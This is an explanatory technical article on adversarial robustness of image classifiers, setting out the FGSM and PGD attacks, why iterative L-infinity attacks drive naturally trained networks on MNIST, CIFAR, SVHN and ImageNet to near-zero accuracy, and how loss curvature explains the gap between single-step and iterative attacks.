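# Why naturally trained image classifiers lose nearly all their accuracy under iterative L-infinity attacks

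## What does it mean for a network to have near-zero robust accuracy?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list. Neural networks correctly label most new pictures in the standard collections of small test pictures. But for almost any picture that such a network labels correctly, someone who knows its internals can compute a slightly altered copy that looks much the same to a person and that the network labels wrongly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named these altered copies adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013).

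Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network still labels correctly when an attacker can alter each one in any way, within a fixed limit on the size of the change. It is close to zero for networks without special hardening. In a typical case from Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli's *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), a WideResNet-28-10, a common network design, labelled 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, but 0% once an attacker could shift every pixel value by up to about 3% of its range.

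### From pixels to a loss

A classifier for K classes takes an image x, a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and computes a score z(i), called a logit, for each class i. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. The logit margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, so it is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong.

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

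p(i) = exp z(i) / Σⱼ exp z(j)

The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the network did on an image whose correct class is y. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to y:

L = −log p(y) = −z(y) + log Σⱼ exp z(j)

Suppose there are three classes, the first is correct, and the logits are 5, 2 and 1. The correct class then has probability 0.94 and the loss is 0.07. If a change to the image moves the logits to 2, 3 and 1, the network wrongly picks the second class. The probability of the correct class drops to 0.24, the loss rises to 1.41, and the margin goes from +3 to −1.

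Natural training, also called standard training, means choosing the network's weights θ so that the average loss over n unmodified training images is as small as possible:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

The training algorithm computes the gradient of this average with respect to the weights, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average, and repeats. Apart from routine mirror flips and crops, the images are used exactly as they appear in the dataset, so the average doesn't measure how the network classifies slightly brighter or darker versions of them.

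An attacker turns the same calculus around. The weights now stay fixed, and the attacker differentiates the loss with respect to the pixels. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write this gradient out as

∇ₓL = −(1 − p(y)) ∇ₓz(y) + Σ p(i) ∇ₓz(i), summing over the wrong classes i ≠ y

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has one entry per pixel value, and the sign of an entry shows whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss. A small step along the gradient lowers the correct class's logit relative to the logits of the wrong classes, each weighted by its current probability. Finding this gradient by backpropagation takes about as much computation as finding the gradients used in training.

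An attack that reads the weights and computes such gradients is a white-box attack. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines the term more broadly, as an attack with full knowledge of the system, and says the main reason to study such attacks is to test a system against the worst case. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, add the principle from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

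### The ball and the two accuracies

The attacker needs a limit, since otherwise it would be enough to swap a cat for a truck. The usual limit is a budget ε, the most that any single pixel value may change. All the images within budget form the L-infinity ball around x:

B(x, ε) = { x′ in [0, 1]ᵈ : |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every j }

The name comes from the L-infinity norm, which measures a change by its largest entry, so the "ball" is a box. The attacker may alter every pixel at once, each by a different amount up to ε.

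Write f(x) for the network's answer, and let 1[…] equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then

clean accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ ]

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ in B(xᵢ, ε) ]

Every image lies in its own ball, so an image that the network already gets wrong counts against both clean and robust accuracy. Robust accuracy can therefore never exceed clean accuracy.

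The L-infinity bound is a narrow model of an attacker. A real attacker might rotate a picture or put a sticker on a road sign, and neither change fits in a small L-infinity ball. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the model is still useful because a network that fails against these small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

### Why 0% is conclusive and 50% is not

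The condition is hard to check because it must hold for every x′. A small colour image might have 3,072 values, each stored as a whole number from 0 to 255. If each value can move by up to 8 in either direction, it has up to 17 options, and the ball contains around 10³⁷⁸⁰ images, too many to check them all. Random sampling is a poor substitute because it measures average behaviour. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

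So researchers run an attack, a procedure that searches the ball and returns one candidate a(xᵢ) for each test image. They then report

measured accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ f(a(xᵢ)) = yᵢ ] ≥ robust accuracy

The inequality holds because a network that classifies every candidate in the ball correctly also classifies the one the attack returned correctly. But the attack can miss an adversarial example that exists, and the image then counts as robust when it is not. Every attack therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower that bound.

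A measured robust accuracy of 0% means that for each test image, the attack has found a picture within the perturbation budget that the network misclassifies. A stronger attack could not lower the figure further. Anyone with the network can confirm the result by running it on those pictures and comparing their pixels with the originals. The result holds regardless of how the pictures were found, provided they stay within the L-infinity ball and have valid pixel values.

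A measured robust accuracy of 50% establishes only that half the images are vulnerable. The rest may be safe, or the attack may have been too weak, which has happened often enough to matter. Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published networks with a fixed set of four attacks and measured lower robust accuracy than published for all but one. One CIFAR-10 network dropped from 52.4% to 18.5%, and an MNIST network dropped from 64.25% to 0.00%.

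Only a proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. For one MNIST network designed to allow such proofs, Croce and Hein cite a verified lower bound of 93.32%, and their own attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies between those figures. Bounds this close are rare, since proving anything about a network of even modest size often takes too much computation.

When researchers run several attacks, they should combine the results image by image. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, explains that reporting only the most successful attack can overstate robust accuracy. If 100 attacks each fool the network on a different 1% of the images, each attack alone leaves 99% accuracy, but the robust accuracy is 0% because every image has an adversarial example.

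### Four datasets and their budgets

Most of the measurements come from four collections:

- MNIST consists of handwritten digits in grey at 28 by 28 pixels, which gives 784 input values, ten classes and 10,000 test images.
- CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, consists of colour photographs of animals and vehicles at 32 by 32 pixels, with 3,072 input values (red, green and blue for each pixel), ten classes and 10,000 test images.
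- CIFAR-100 has the same format and the same number of test images, spread over 100 classes.
- SVHN consists of house-number digits from Google Street View, again in colour with 3,072 input values, and has ten classes and, by the count in MLDatasets' *The Street View House Numbers (SVHN) Dataset*, 26,032 test images.

The usual budget is 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255, or about 0.031, for the other three. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used these values for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

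On a 0-to-255 scale, a budget of 8/255 lets a pixel value of 100 change to anything between 92 and 108. In a photograph, such changes look like faint noise at most. The MNIST budget of 0.3, on a 0-to-1 scale, is almost ten times larger and plainly visible. It can turn a black pixel dark grey, at 0.3, and a white one light grey, at 0.7. It is still reasonable to expect a classifier to withstand these changes, because the digits are nearly pure black and white. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, note that each pixel roughly encodes "ink" or "no ink", and that people read digits with changes of this order without difficulty. For a purely black-and-white digit, rounding each pixel to the nearer of 0 and 1 would undo any attack at 0.3.

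With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can beat guessing. Carlini and colleagues estimate that noise makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable at around 0.2, which is still more than six times the usual budget. At the usual budgets, misclassifications are therefore the network's errors, because the image still shows what it showed before the attack.

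### Worse than guessing

Random guessing is right 10% of the time with ten classes and 1% of the time on CIFAR-100. A network that answered "cat" to every CIFAR-10 image would also score 10%, because a tenth of the test images are cats. It would keep that score under any attack, since changing the pixels never changes its answer. Its robust accuracy would therefore be higher than that of a naturally trained network at 0%, even though it is useless as a classifier. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against a strong attack, some of them settled on one fixed class in this way.

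Robust accuracy can fall below chance because the attacker knows the right answer and picks a change to the image that moves the network's prediction away from it. Random guesses are unrelated to the right answer, so some are correct by luck. A fixed network gives the same answer each time it receives the same altered image, so once the attacker finds a change that produces any of the nine wrong classes, the network will misclassify that altered image every time.

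Szegedy and colleagues showed that deliberately chosen changes reduce accuracy far more than random noise does. They added random noise to MNIST digits with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white. People could hardly read the results, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. It got none right when the changes were deliberately chosen, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Accuracy under attack can therefore fall below chance, so a result of 10% on CIFAR-10, which is chance for that dataset, may simply mean that the attack could lower it further.

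### Where the test came from

The idea of defeating a classifier by altering its input predates deep learning. NIST traces it to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and studies of spam filters in 2004. In 2013, groups led by Biggio and Szegedy independently used gradients to find the alterations. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean distance, that would produce a chosen wrong label. They succeeded on every sample they tried, with both digit and photograph classifiers.

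A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced that slow search with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step along the sign of the loss gradient. They measured the change by the L-infinity norm. They justified this norm by arguing that a file with 8 bits per value discards all differences smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should not react to a change below that size, however many pixels it affects. With a budget of 0.25, the single step fooled one of their MNIST networks on 89.4% of the test digits, leaving about one in ten classified correctly.

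Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, split the single step into many small ones and kept each intermediate image inside the ball. On a network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the repeated steps lowered accuracy more than the single step did at small and moderate budgets. They also warned that neither method is certain to succeed on a given image.

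Mądry and colleagues made the iterative attack the standard test. They started it from random points in the ball, called it projected gradient descent (PGD), and treated it as a general way to search for the highest loss within the budget. They also used it for adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. By 2020, Croce and Hein called PGD the most popular white-box attack. The naturally trained networks that Mądry and colleagues used for comparison reached 99.2% clean accuracy on MNIST and 95.2% on CIFAR-10. FGSM alone, at a budget of 0.3, reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 6.4%.

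## How far does accuracy fall on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100?

FGSM left the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues with 6.4% accuracy, but an iterative attack can reduce accuracy to zero. In *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, Wang and Yu (2019) trained a similar small network on unmodified digits. Its accuracy was 99.40% on clean images, 23.70% under FGSM at the same budget of 0.3, and 0.00% under ten steps of PGD with a step size of a quarter of the budget.

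For the other three datasets, the most convenient measurements come from *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019), because it uses the same network design for all three. This design, WRN-28-10, is a wide residual network with 28 layers, each ten times as wide as in the basic version. Zhang and Wang trained a copy on each dataset in the ordinary way, then attacked it at 8/255 with FGSM and with PGD of up to 100 steps.

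Several other groups have published figures for undefended networks, usually as a baseline for a defence. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) and *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (Xu, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) both report these figures for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, places an undefended network last. It scores networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled.

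All accuracies in the table are percentages. PGD-20 means PGD with 20 steps, and a dash marks a figure the source does not give.

| Dataset | Network | Source | Budget | Clean | FGSM | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | small convolutional | Mądry and colleagues | 0.3 | 99.2 | 6.4 | – |
| MNIST | small convolutional | Wang and Yu | 0.3 | 99.40 | 23.70 | 0.00 (PGD-10) |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | Zhang and Wang | 8/255 | 95.6 | 36.9 | 0.0 (PGD-10 to PGD-100) |
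| CIFAR-10 | WRN-32-10 | Shafahi and colleagues | 8/255 | 95.01 | – | 0.00 (PGD-20, PGD-100) |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-4 | Xu and colleagues | 8/255 | 94.10 | – | 0.00 (PGD-20, PGD-100) |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | Xu and colleagues | 8/255 | 94.76 | – | 0.00 (PGD-20, PGD-100) |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | RobustBench | 8/255 | 94.78 | – | 0.0 (AutoAttack) |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | Wang and Yu | 8/256 | 91.59 | 57.31 | 1.32 (PGD-10) |
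| CIFAR-10 | wide ResNet | Wang and Yu | 8/256 | 94.69 | 62.36 | 1.08 (PGD-10) |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 (PGD-20) |
| CIFAR-10 | wide ResNet | Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 (PGD-20) |
| SVHN | WRN-28-10 | Zhang and Wang | 8/255 | 97.2 | 53.0 | 0.3 (PGD-20), 0.1 (PGD-100) |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 | Zhang and Wang | 8/255 | 79.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 (PGD-20, PGD-100) |
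| CIFAR-100 | WRN-32-10 | Shafahi and colleagues | 8/255 | 78.84 | – | 0.00 (PGD-20, PGD-100) |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-4 | Xu and colleagues | 8/255 | 74.84 | – | 0.00 (PGD-20, PGD-100) |

### How well the results replicate

Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network went from about 9,500 correct answers out of 10,000 to none.

The choice of loss makes no visible difference here. Zhang and Wang also ran PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which uses the logit margin instead of the cross-entropy. The results matched those of ordinary PGD to the decimal for all three undefended networks.

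Not all rows in the table are independent replications. *Adversarial Training for Free!* and the paper by Xu and colleagues share three authors. RobustBench's undefended network has the same design and scores as the one Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli report, so it is probably the same network. The results still come from four separate research groups and a public benchmark, and they agree closely.

Researchers who propose a defence have an incentive to choose weak baselines, because a low baseline makes the defence look better. The attack results are easy to check. The baseline networks could have been trained carelessly, but clean accuracies around 95% on CIFAR-10 don't suggest that they were.

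### The CIFAR-10 results that stay above zero

Mądry and colleagues' wide network was 4.1% accurate after 7 steps of PGD and 3.5% accurate after 20. It still classified about 350 test images correctly after 20 steps, too many to explain by rounding.

A second experiment in the same paper suggests that the network was not robust on these images and that the attack failed to find adversarial examples that existed. The researchers ran PGD with 7 steps on one naturally trained wide network, then gave the altered images to another network of the same design, trained from a different random start. The second network's accuracy was 0.0%, lower than the 4.1% that came from attacking the network directly. Unless the trained copies in the two experiments differed a great deal, the direct attack must have missed adversarial examples inside the ball. One possible cause is that when a network is almost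 certain of the right answer, the loss gradient can become too small for the computer to represent, so its sign no longer guides the attack.

Shafahi and colleagues found a similar result in their replication. They trained a wide network with Mądry and colleagues' settings, and PGD-20 reduced its accuracy to 0.00%.

Wang and Yu's two CIFAR-10 networks kept a little over 1% accuracy after a ten-step attack, and it is unclear whether a longer attack would have reduced that to zero. In their tests, adversarial images generated on a separately trained network were less effective than the direct attack, leaving accuracy at 22.88% for the ordinary network and 9.14% for the wide one.

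Mądry and colleagues inspected an adversarially trained MNIST network and found that its first layer discarded faint pixel values. They built similar filters into other networks by hand, hoping to make them robust without adversarial training, but PGD fooled those networks on every test image.

### What differs between the datasets

SVHN is the only one of Zhang and Wang's three datasets where accuracy stays above zero under the iterative attack. Of the 26,032 test images, 0.3% (roughly 80) are still classified correctly after 20 steps, and 0.1% (roughly 26) after 100. A longer attack or another starting point may cause the rest to be misclassified, but the published figures can't rule out that a few images have no adversarial example within this perturbation budget.

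The datasets differ much more under FGSM. Its single step reduced accuracy to 55% of its clean value on SVHN, 39% on CIFAR-10 and 13% on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100's lower clean accuracy therefore only partly explains its 10.0% accuracy under FGSM.

The number of classes probably matters. The attack succeeds if the altered image lands in any wrong class, and CIFAR-100 has 99 wrong classes while CIFAR-10 has nine. Many of the 100 classes are also similar, such as oak and maple trees, so even a poorly chosen step may move the image into one of them. CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many training images per class. No experiment in these papers separates the three influences. The 10.0% accuracy is still ten times that of random guessing on 100 classes, whereas the iterative attack pushes accuracy well below guessing on every dataset.

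FGSM scores also vary widely between papers on the same dataset. Naturally trained CIFAR-10 networks score from 27.5% to 62.36%, and the two MNIST networks differ by a factor of almost four. Budgets of 8/255 and 8/256 are too close to explain the CIFAR-10 range. Under iterative attack, the same CIFAR-10 networks all score between 0% and 3.5%. A single-step score depends heavily on details of the individual network and is a poor basis for comparing networks or datasets.

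### Other images and newer networks

Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but shows clothing instead of digits. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained a small convolutional network on it to 91.61% clean accuracy, then attacked it with PGD-20 from three random starting points per image. At a budget of 0.1, a third of the usual MNIST budget, the network classified none of the 10,000 test images correctly.

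ImageNet is a harder test of generality because its photographs are larger and cover 1,000 classes. Shafahi and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, at a budget of only 2/255. Its accuracy fell from 76.038% to 0.166% with 10 steps, 0.052% with 50 and 0.036% with 100. The attacked network therefore classified 83, 26 and 18 of the 50,000 validation images correctly, while random guessing would get about 50 right.

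All these networks are convolutional: they slide small filters across the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes how each patch relates to the others. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compares four vision transformers and two ResNets that learned their features from unlabelled images. They classify between 73% and 78% of clean ImageNet images correctly. Under one of the harsher PGD configurations, accuracy fell to 0.00% for two transformers, 1.14% for a third, and 0.18% and 1.06% for the ResNets.

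The fourth transformer, a larger model trained with DINO, kept 8.58% accuracy. Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced this to 0%, but that attack usually limits the Euclidean size of the change, so its success doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist within the L-infinity budget. The 8.58% is therefore still an upper bound on accuracy within that budget, and it is unclear how far below it the true value lies. Milder PGD configurations left the six networks with accuracies between 26% and 58%, so such figures are hard to interpret without the attack's settings.

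CLIP differs even more from the networks in the table. It learns from images paired with captions, and it classifies a new image by finding the best match among phrases such as "a photo of a dog". It trains without attacked images, though this isn't natural training in the strict sense because there is no fixed list of labels. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports undefended CLIP's accuracy under AutoAttack on 15 datasets. Accuracy is 0.00% on ten of them, including ImageNet and CIFAR-100, and 4.09% on CIFAR-10. The highest is 16.23%, on STL-10, a set of ten easily distinguished kinds of animals and vehicles. The mean is 2.69%.

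*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) reports a similar average accuracy for CLIP under attack, just under 4% over 15 datasets. Further training on unmodified images raised it to only 6–7%. Researchers often test CLIP at budgets between 1/255 and 4/255, well below the CIFAR-10 standard of 8/255, so these figures are not comparable with the zeros in the table and may well shrink at the larger budget.

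*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports a smaller drop on a different task, answering questions about images. The accuracy of Llama 3.2 Vision, a language model that accepts images, fell by about 10 percentage points under attack and then levelled off as the attack budget grew. A model can sometimes guess such answers from the wording of the question alone, and changing the pixels doesn't affect those guesses. An attacker with a large enough budget can erase the image altogether, so the levelling-off suggests either that the questions depend on the image less than one would think or that the attack wasn't finding the most damaging changes. The result doesn't show that an undefended image classifier can withstand a strong attack.

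### Do larger networks or more training data help?

In most direct comparisons, network size makes little difference to accuracy under iterative attack, and the larger network doesn't always do better. Xu and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 networks have 5.85 million and 46.16 million adjustable weights, and both score 0.00%. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the wide CIFAR-10 network kept 3.5% accuracy and the ordinary one 0.8%, but in Wang and Yu's, the wide network kept slightly less than the ordinary one, 1.08% against 1.32%. The largest gap is between the two DINO transformers, where the larger kept 8.58% and the smaller 0.00%, though a stronger attack might close it. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a network that had two filters in its first layer and repeatedly doubled its size. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) summarizes the naturally trained networks' accuracy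 under PGD as zero at every size.

Larger networks are somewhat more accurate under FGSM, a single-step attack. Widening them raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 27.5% to 32.7% in Mądry and colleagues' experiments, and from 57.31% to 62.36% in Wang and Yu's. Someone who tested only with a single step could easily conclude that making networks larger was gradually making them robust.

Two papers tested newer, much larger models. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP models up to the large ViT-g/14 version against image changes of up to 2/255, and concluded that robustness to them required a specially hardened image encoder. *Dithering Defense* (2026) covers three sizes of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on 142 million images without labels, ranging from 21 million to 300 million weights. The task was to retrieve other photographs of the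 same Oxford landmark, scored by mean average precision, which is 100% for a perfect ranking. With image changes of up to 3/255, all three sizes scored below 1.6% under each of three attacks.

The same three models improve steadily with size on images with ordinary corruptions, such as noise and blur. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the failure rate on these images falls from 28.3% for the smallest model to 11.4% for the largest. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes a similar contrast within a single model, the smallest DINOv2, which handles blurring, JPEG compression and the removal of colour well but performs very badly under plain PGD. Good results on naturally degraded images are therefore not evidence of robust accuracy.

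The evidence that more training data doesn't solve the problem is less direct. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, ImageNet has more than a million, and the original CLIP was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. Accuracy under attack is near zero at all three scales. Network designs, image sizes and perturbation budgets also differ, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of data. More data could still help modestly, but thousands of times more ordinary images have not been enough to make a network robust.

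## Why does an iterative attack succeed where a single step fails?

FGSM left Zhang and Wang's naturally trained CIFAR-10 network with more than a third of its accuracy, while ten steps of PGD left it with none. PGD is more effective because it recomputes the loss gradient after every short step, whereas FGSM computes it only once, at the original image.

### How FGSM follows from a linear approximation

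The attacker wants the change δ that raises the loss the most, with no entry of δ larger than ε in size. Finding the best such change is NP-hard, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, note, so no known method solves every case efficiently. FGSM therefore replaces the loss with its linear approximation at the image. If g is the gradient of the loss at x, then

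L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σⱼ gⱼδⱼ

The budget limits each δⱼ separately, so the attacker can pick the best value for each pixel without regard to the others. The term gⱼδⱼ can be at most ε|gⱼ|. It reaches that value when δⱼ has the full size ε and the same sign as gⱼ. The best change under the approximation is therefore

δ = ε · sign(g)

and it raises the approximate loss by ε Σⱼ|gⱼ|.

The attack uses only the sign of each gⱼ because the L-infinity limit applies to each pixel separately. The size of gⱼ determines how much moving pixel j changes the loss, but not how far the pixel should move. If the gradient is (3, −0.01) and each pixel can move by at most 0.03, the best change is (+0.03, −0.03). The second pixel hardly affects the loss, but moving it doesn't reduce how far the first can move. If the limit were on the Euclidean length of the change, the two pixels would share it, and the best change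 would point along the gradient.

FGSM's linear approximation is exact for a linear classifier. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) shows that an attacker can shift the difference between two classes' scores by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a logistic regression model, which is linear, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, and no other attack with the same ε could have raised it further. More generally, FGSM is optimal for any network whose gradient stays constant throughout the ε-ball.

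### The steps of PGD

PGD doesn't need the gradient to be constant over the whole ball, only roughly constant over one short step. It works as follows:

1. Start at a random point x⁰ in the ball, by adding to each pixel value a random amount between −ε and ε and clipping the result to valid pixel values.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current image xᵗ.
3. Move every pixel value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss: z = xᵗ + α · sign(g).
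4. Project z back onto the ball. Any value that has moved more than ε from the original goes back to the nearest value within the budget.
5. Clip all values to the range from 0 to 1. The result is xᵗ⁺¹.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the attack has taken k steps.

One formula covers the projection and the clipping:

xⱼᵗ⁺¹ = min( max( zⱼ, xⱼ − ε, 0 ), xⱼ + ε, 1 )

A pixel that starts at 0.02 may range from 0 to 0.051 when the budget is 0.031. Projection onto an arbitrary shape can take a lot of computation, but the L-infinity ball is a box, so the attack can project each pixel separately.

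The attack is called projected gradient descent because it descends the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing the loss. Mądry and colleagues kept FGSM's use of the gradient's sign because it makes the step size easier to choose. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly α, however steep or flat the loss is. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), they also pointed out that the repeated small steps of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio were already a form of projected gradient descent, a standard method in optimisation.

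### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels, and let a and b be the changes to them, measured in units of the budget, so that ε = 1. (The example ignores the limits on valid pixel values.) Let the logit margin be

m(a, b) = 0.6 − a − 0.2b + 1.5ab

The unaltered image has a margin of 0.6, and the attacker wants to make it negative. At the origin, the slope of the margin is −1 in a and −0.2 in b, so raising either pixel lowers the margin. FGSM raises both by the full budget, to (1, 1), where the linear approximation gives a margin of −0.6. The true margin there is 0.9, because the product term 1.5ab adds 1.5. That term is zero at the origin and doesn't affect the slopes there. The network still classifies the image correctly, by a wider margin than before the attack.

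Now take steps of 0.25 from the same starting point:

| Changes (a, b) | Margin | Slope in a | Slope in b | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.60 | −1.00 | −0.20 | raise a, raise b |
| (0.25, 0.25) | 0.39 | −0.63 | +0.18 | raise a, lower b |
| (0.50, 0) | 0.10 | −1.00 | +0.55 | raise a, lower b |
| (0.75, −0.25) | −0.38 | −1.38 | +0.93 | raise a, lower b |

The first step moves in the same direction as FGSM. But once a has reached 0.25, raising b increases the margin instead of lowering it. The iterative attack recomputes the gradient at each step, so it begins to lower b. The third step produces an error. If the attack continues, projection holds a at 1 while b keeps falling, and after six steps the attack reaches (1, −1), where the margin is −1.7, the lowest value in the box.

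A shorter single step wouldn't have helped. The margin never drops below 0.36 along the diagonal that FGSM follows, so FGSM fails at every budget, even though misclassified points exist once the budget exceeds about 0.42. Below a budget of about 0.13, FGSM does choose the best corner of the box, but no change that small can cause an error.

The example also shows why PGD starts at random points. From (−0.5, 0.8), the same steps lead to the opposite corner, (−1, 1), where the margin is only −0.1. This corner is a local optimum because no small move from it lowers the margin. If the original margin had been 0.8 instead of 0.6, this run would have ended on a correctly classified image, while the run from the origin would still have ended on a misclassified one.

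### Is the loss of a real network curved in this way?

Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, the logits are an exactly linear function of the pixels. Each switch changes the gradient abruptly. Over a distance comparable to the budget, many units switch and the function curves, even though it has no curvature in the usual sense at any single point.

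*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) measured this bend by comparing gradients a finite distance apart, at 100 test images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The loss of a naturally trained ResNet-18 curved strongly, mostly in a few directions, and some further training on adversarial images made it much flatter. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that robust training reduces curvature, adjusted for gradient size, by more than a factor of a thousand. *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (2018) plots the loss around CIFAR-10 images and shows a small, sharp valley for the natural network and a wide, flat one for the robust network.

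If curvature makes FGSM fail, the gap between one-step and many-step attacks should be smaller on the flatter network, and it is. At a budget of 4/255, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' natural CIFAR-10 network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM, 0.5% under PGD-7 and 0.2% under PGD-20. After the further training that flattened it, the network kept 61.0%, 57.2% and 56.9%. Taking twenty steps instead of one then lowered accuracy by only about four percentage points.

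The linear approximation is also especially inaccurate in the direction FGSM steps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the true loss with the approximation for changes of the same maximum size but different Euclidean lengths, on both a natural and an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The error grew with the length of the change and was much larger along FGSM's direction than along random ones. Measurements by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that this is because FGSM's full step moves far in a direction where the slope changes quickly. In their natural network, the gradient has an average cosine of 0.43 with the direction of strongest curvature, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

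This curvature doesn't protect the network. In the two-pixel example, the product term raises the margin by 1.5 at the corner FGSM reaches and lowers it by 1.5 at the corner PGD reaches. In a related result, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove that when a quadratic describes the loss well and the slope is held fixed, more curvature means that a smaller change can cause an error. Suppose the loss has to rise by 1 for an error and its slope is 1. Without curvature, the smallest sufficient change has Euclidean length 1. With a curvature of 4 along the gradient, a length of 0.5 is enough.

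A single step also falls far short of an iterative attack on ImageNet photographs. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) attacked an undefended Inception v3 network on 1,000 test images with a variant of FGSM that steps towards the least likely class. On average, the loss it reached was 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached. Its share of the highest loss in the ball may be even smaller, since, as *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) explains, the iterative attack gives only a lower bound on that maximum. The changes made by the two attacks had an average cosine similarity of 0.13. If every pixel value had moved by the full budget, this would mean that the attacks moved about 57% of them in the same direction, compared with 50% expected by chance.

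Computing a second gradient makes the attack much stronger. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests at 16/256, one full step left Inception v3 with 30.4% accuracy, and two half-size steps left 13.7%. A random half-step followed by one gradient half-step left 20.0%. The random and gradient half-steps cancel out on roughly half of the pixels, so this attack changes far fewer pixels than the single full step, yet it lowers accuracy more. Mądry and colleagues saw the same effect on CIFAR-10, where a naturally trained network had 27.5% accuracy under FGSM alone and 19.6% when a small random move came first. Seven steps of PGD lowered its accuracy to 1.2%.

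### Is the trouble that FGSM only visits corners?

An iterative attack succeeds where a single step fails because it picks a better corner of the L-infinity box, which has about 10⁹²⁵ corners in 3,072 dimensions. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) attributes FGSM's weakness to its fixed jump of size ε, which does leave most of the box unexplored, but the unexplored interior doesn't seem to matter. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training networks on PGD images after pushing every pixel change out to +ε or −ε, so that only corners remained. These networks were 50.64% accurate under a strong attack, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Training on FGSM images, which are also corners, ended at 0.00%.

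In the same paper, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM images at 8/255 and tracked its gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the ball and close to 0 if the gradients are nearly perpendicular. For about 23 passes through the training data, PGD's average loss was never more than 5% higher than FGSM's. Then, within a single pass, the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 and FGSM stopped working as an attack. Accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%.

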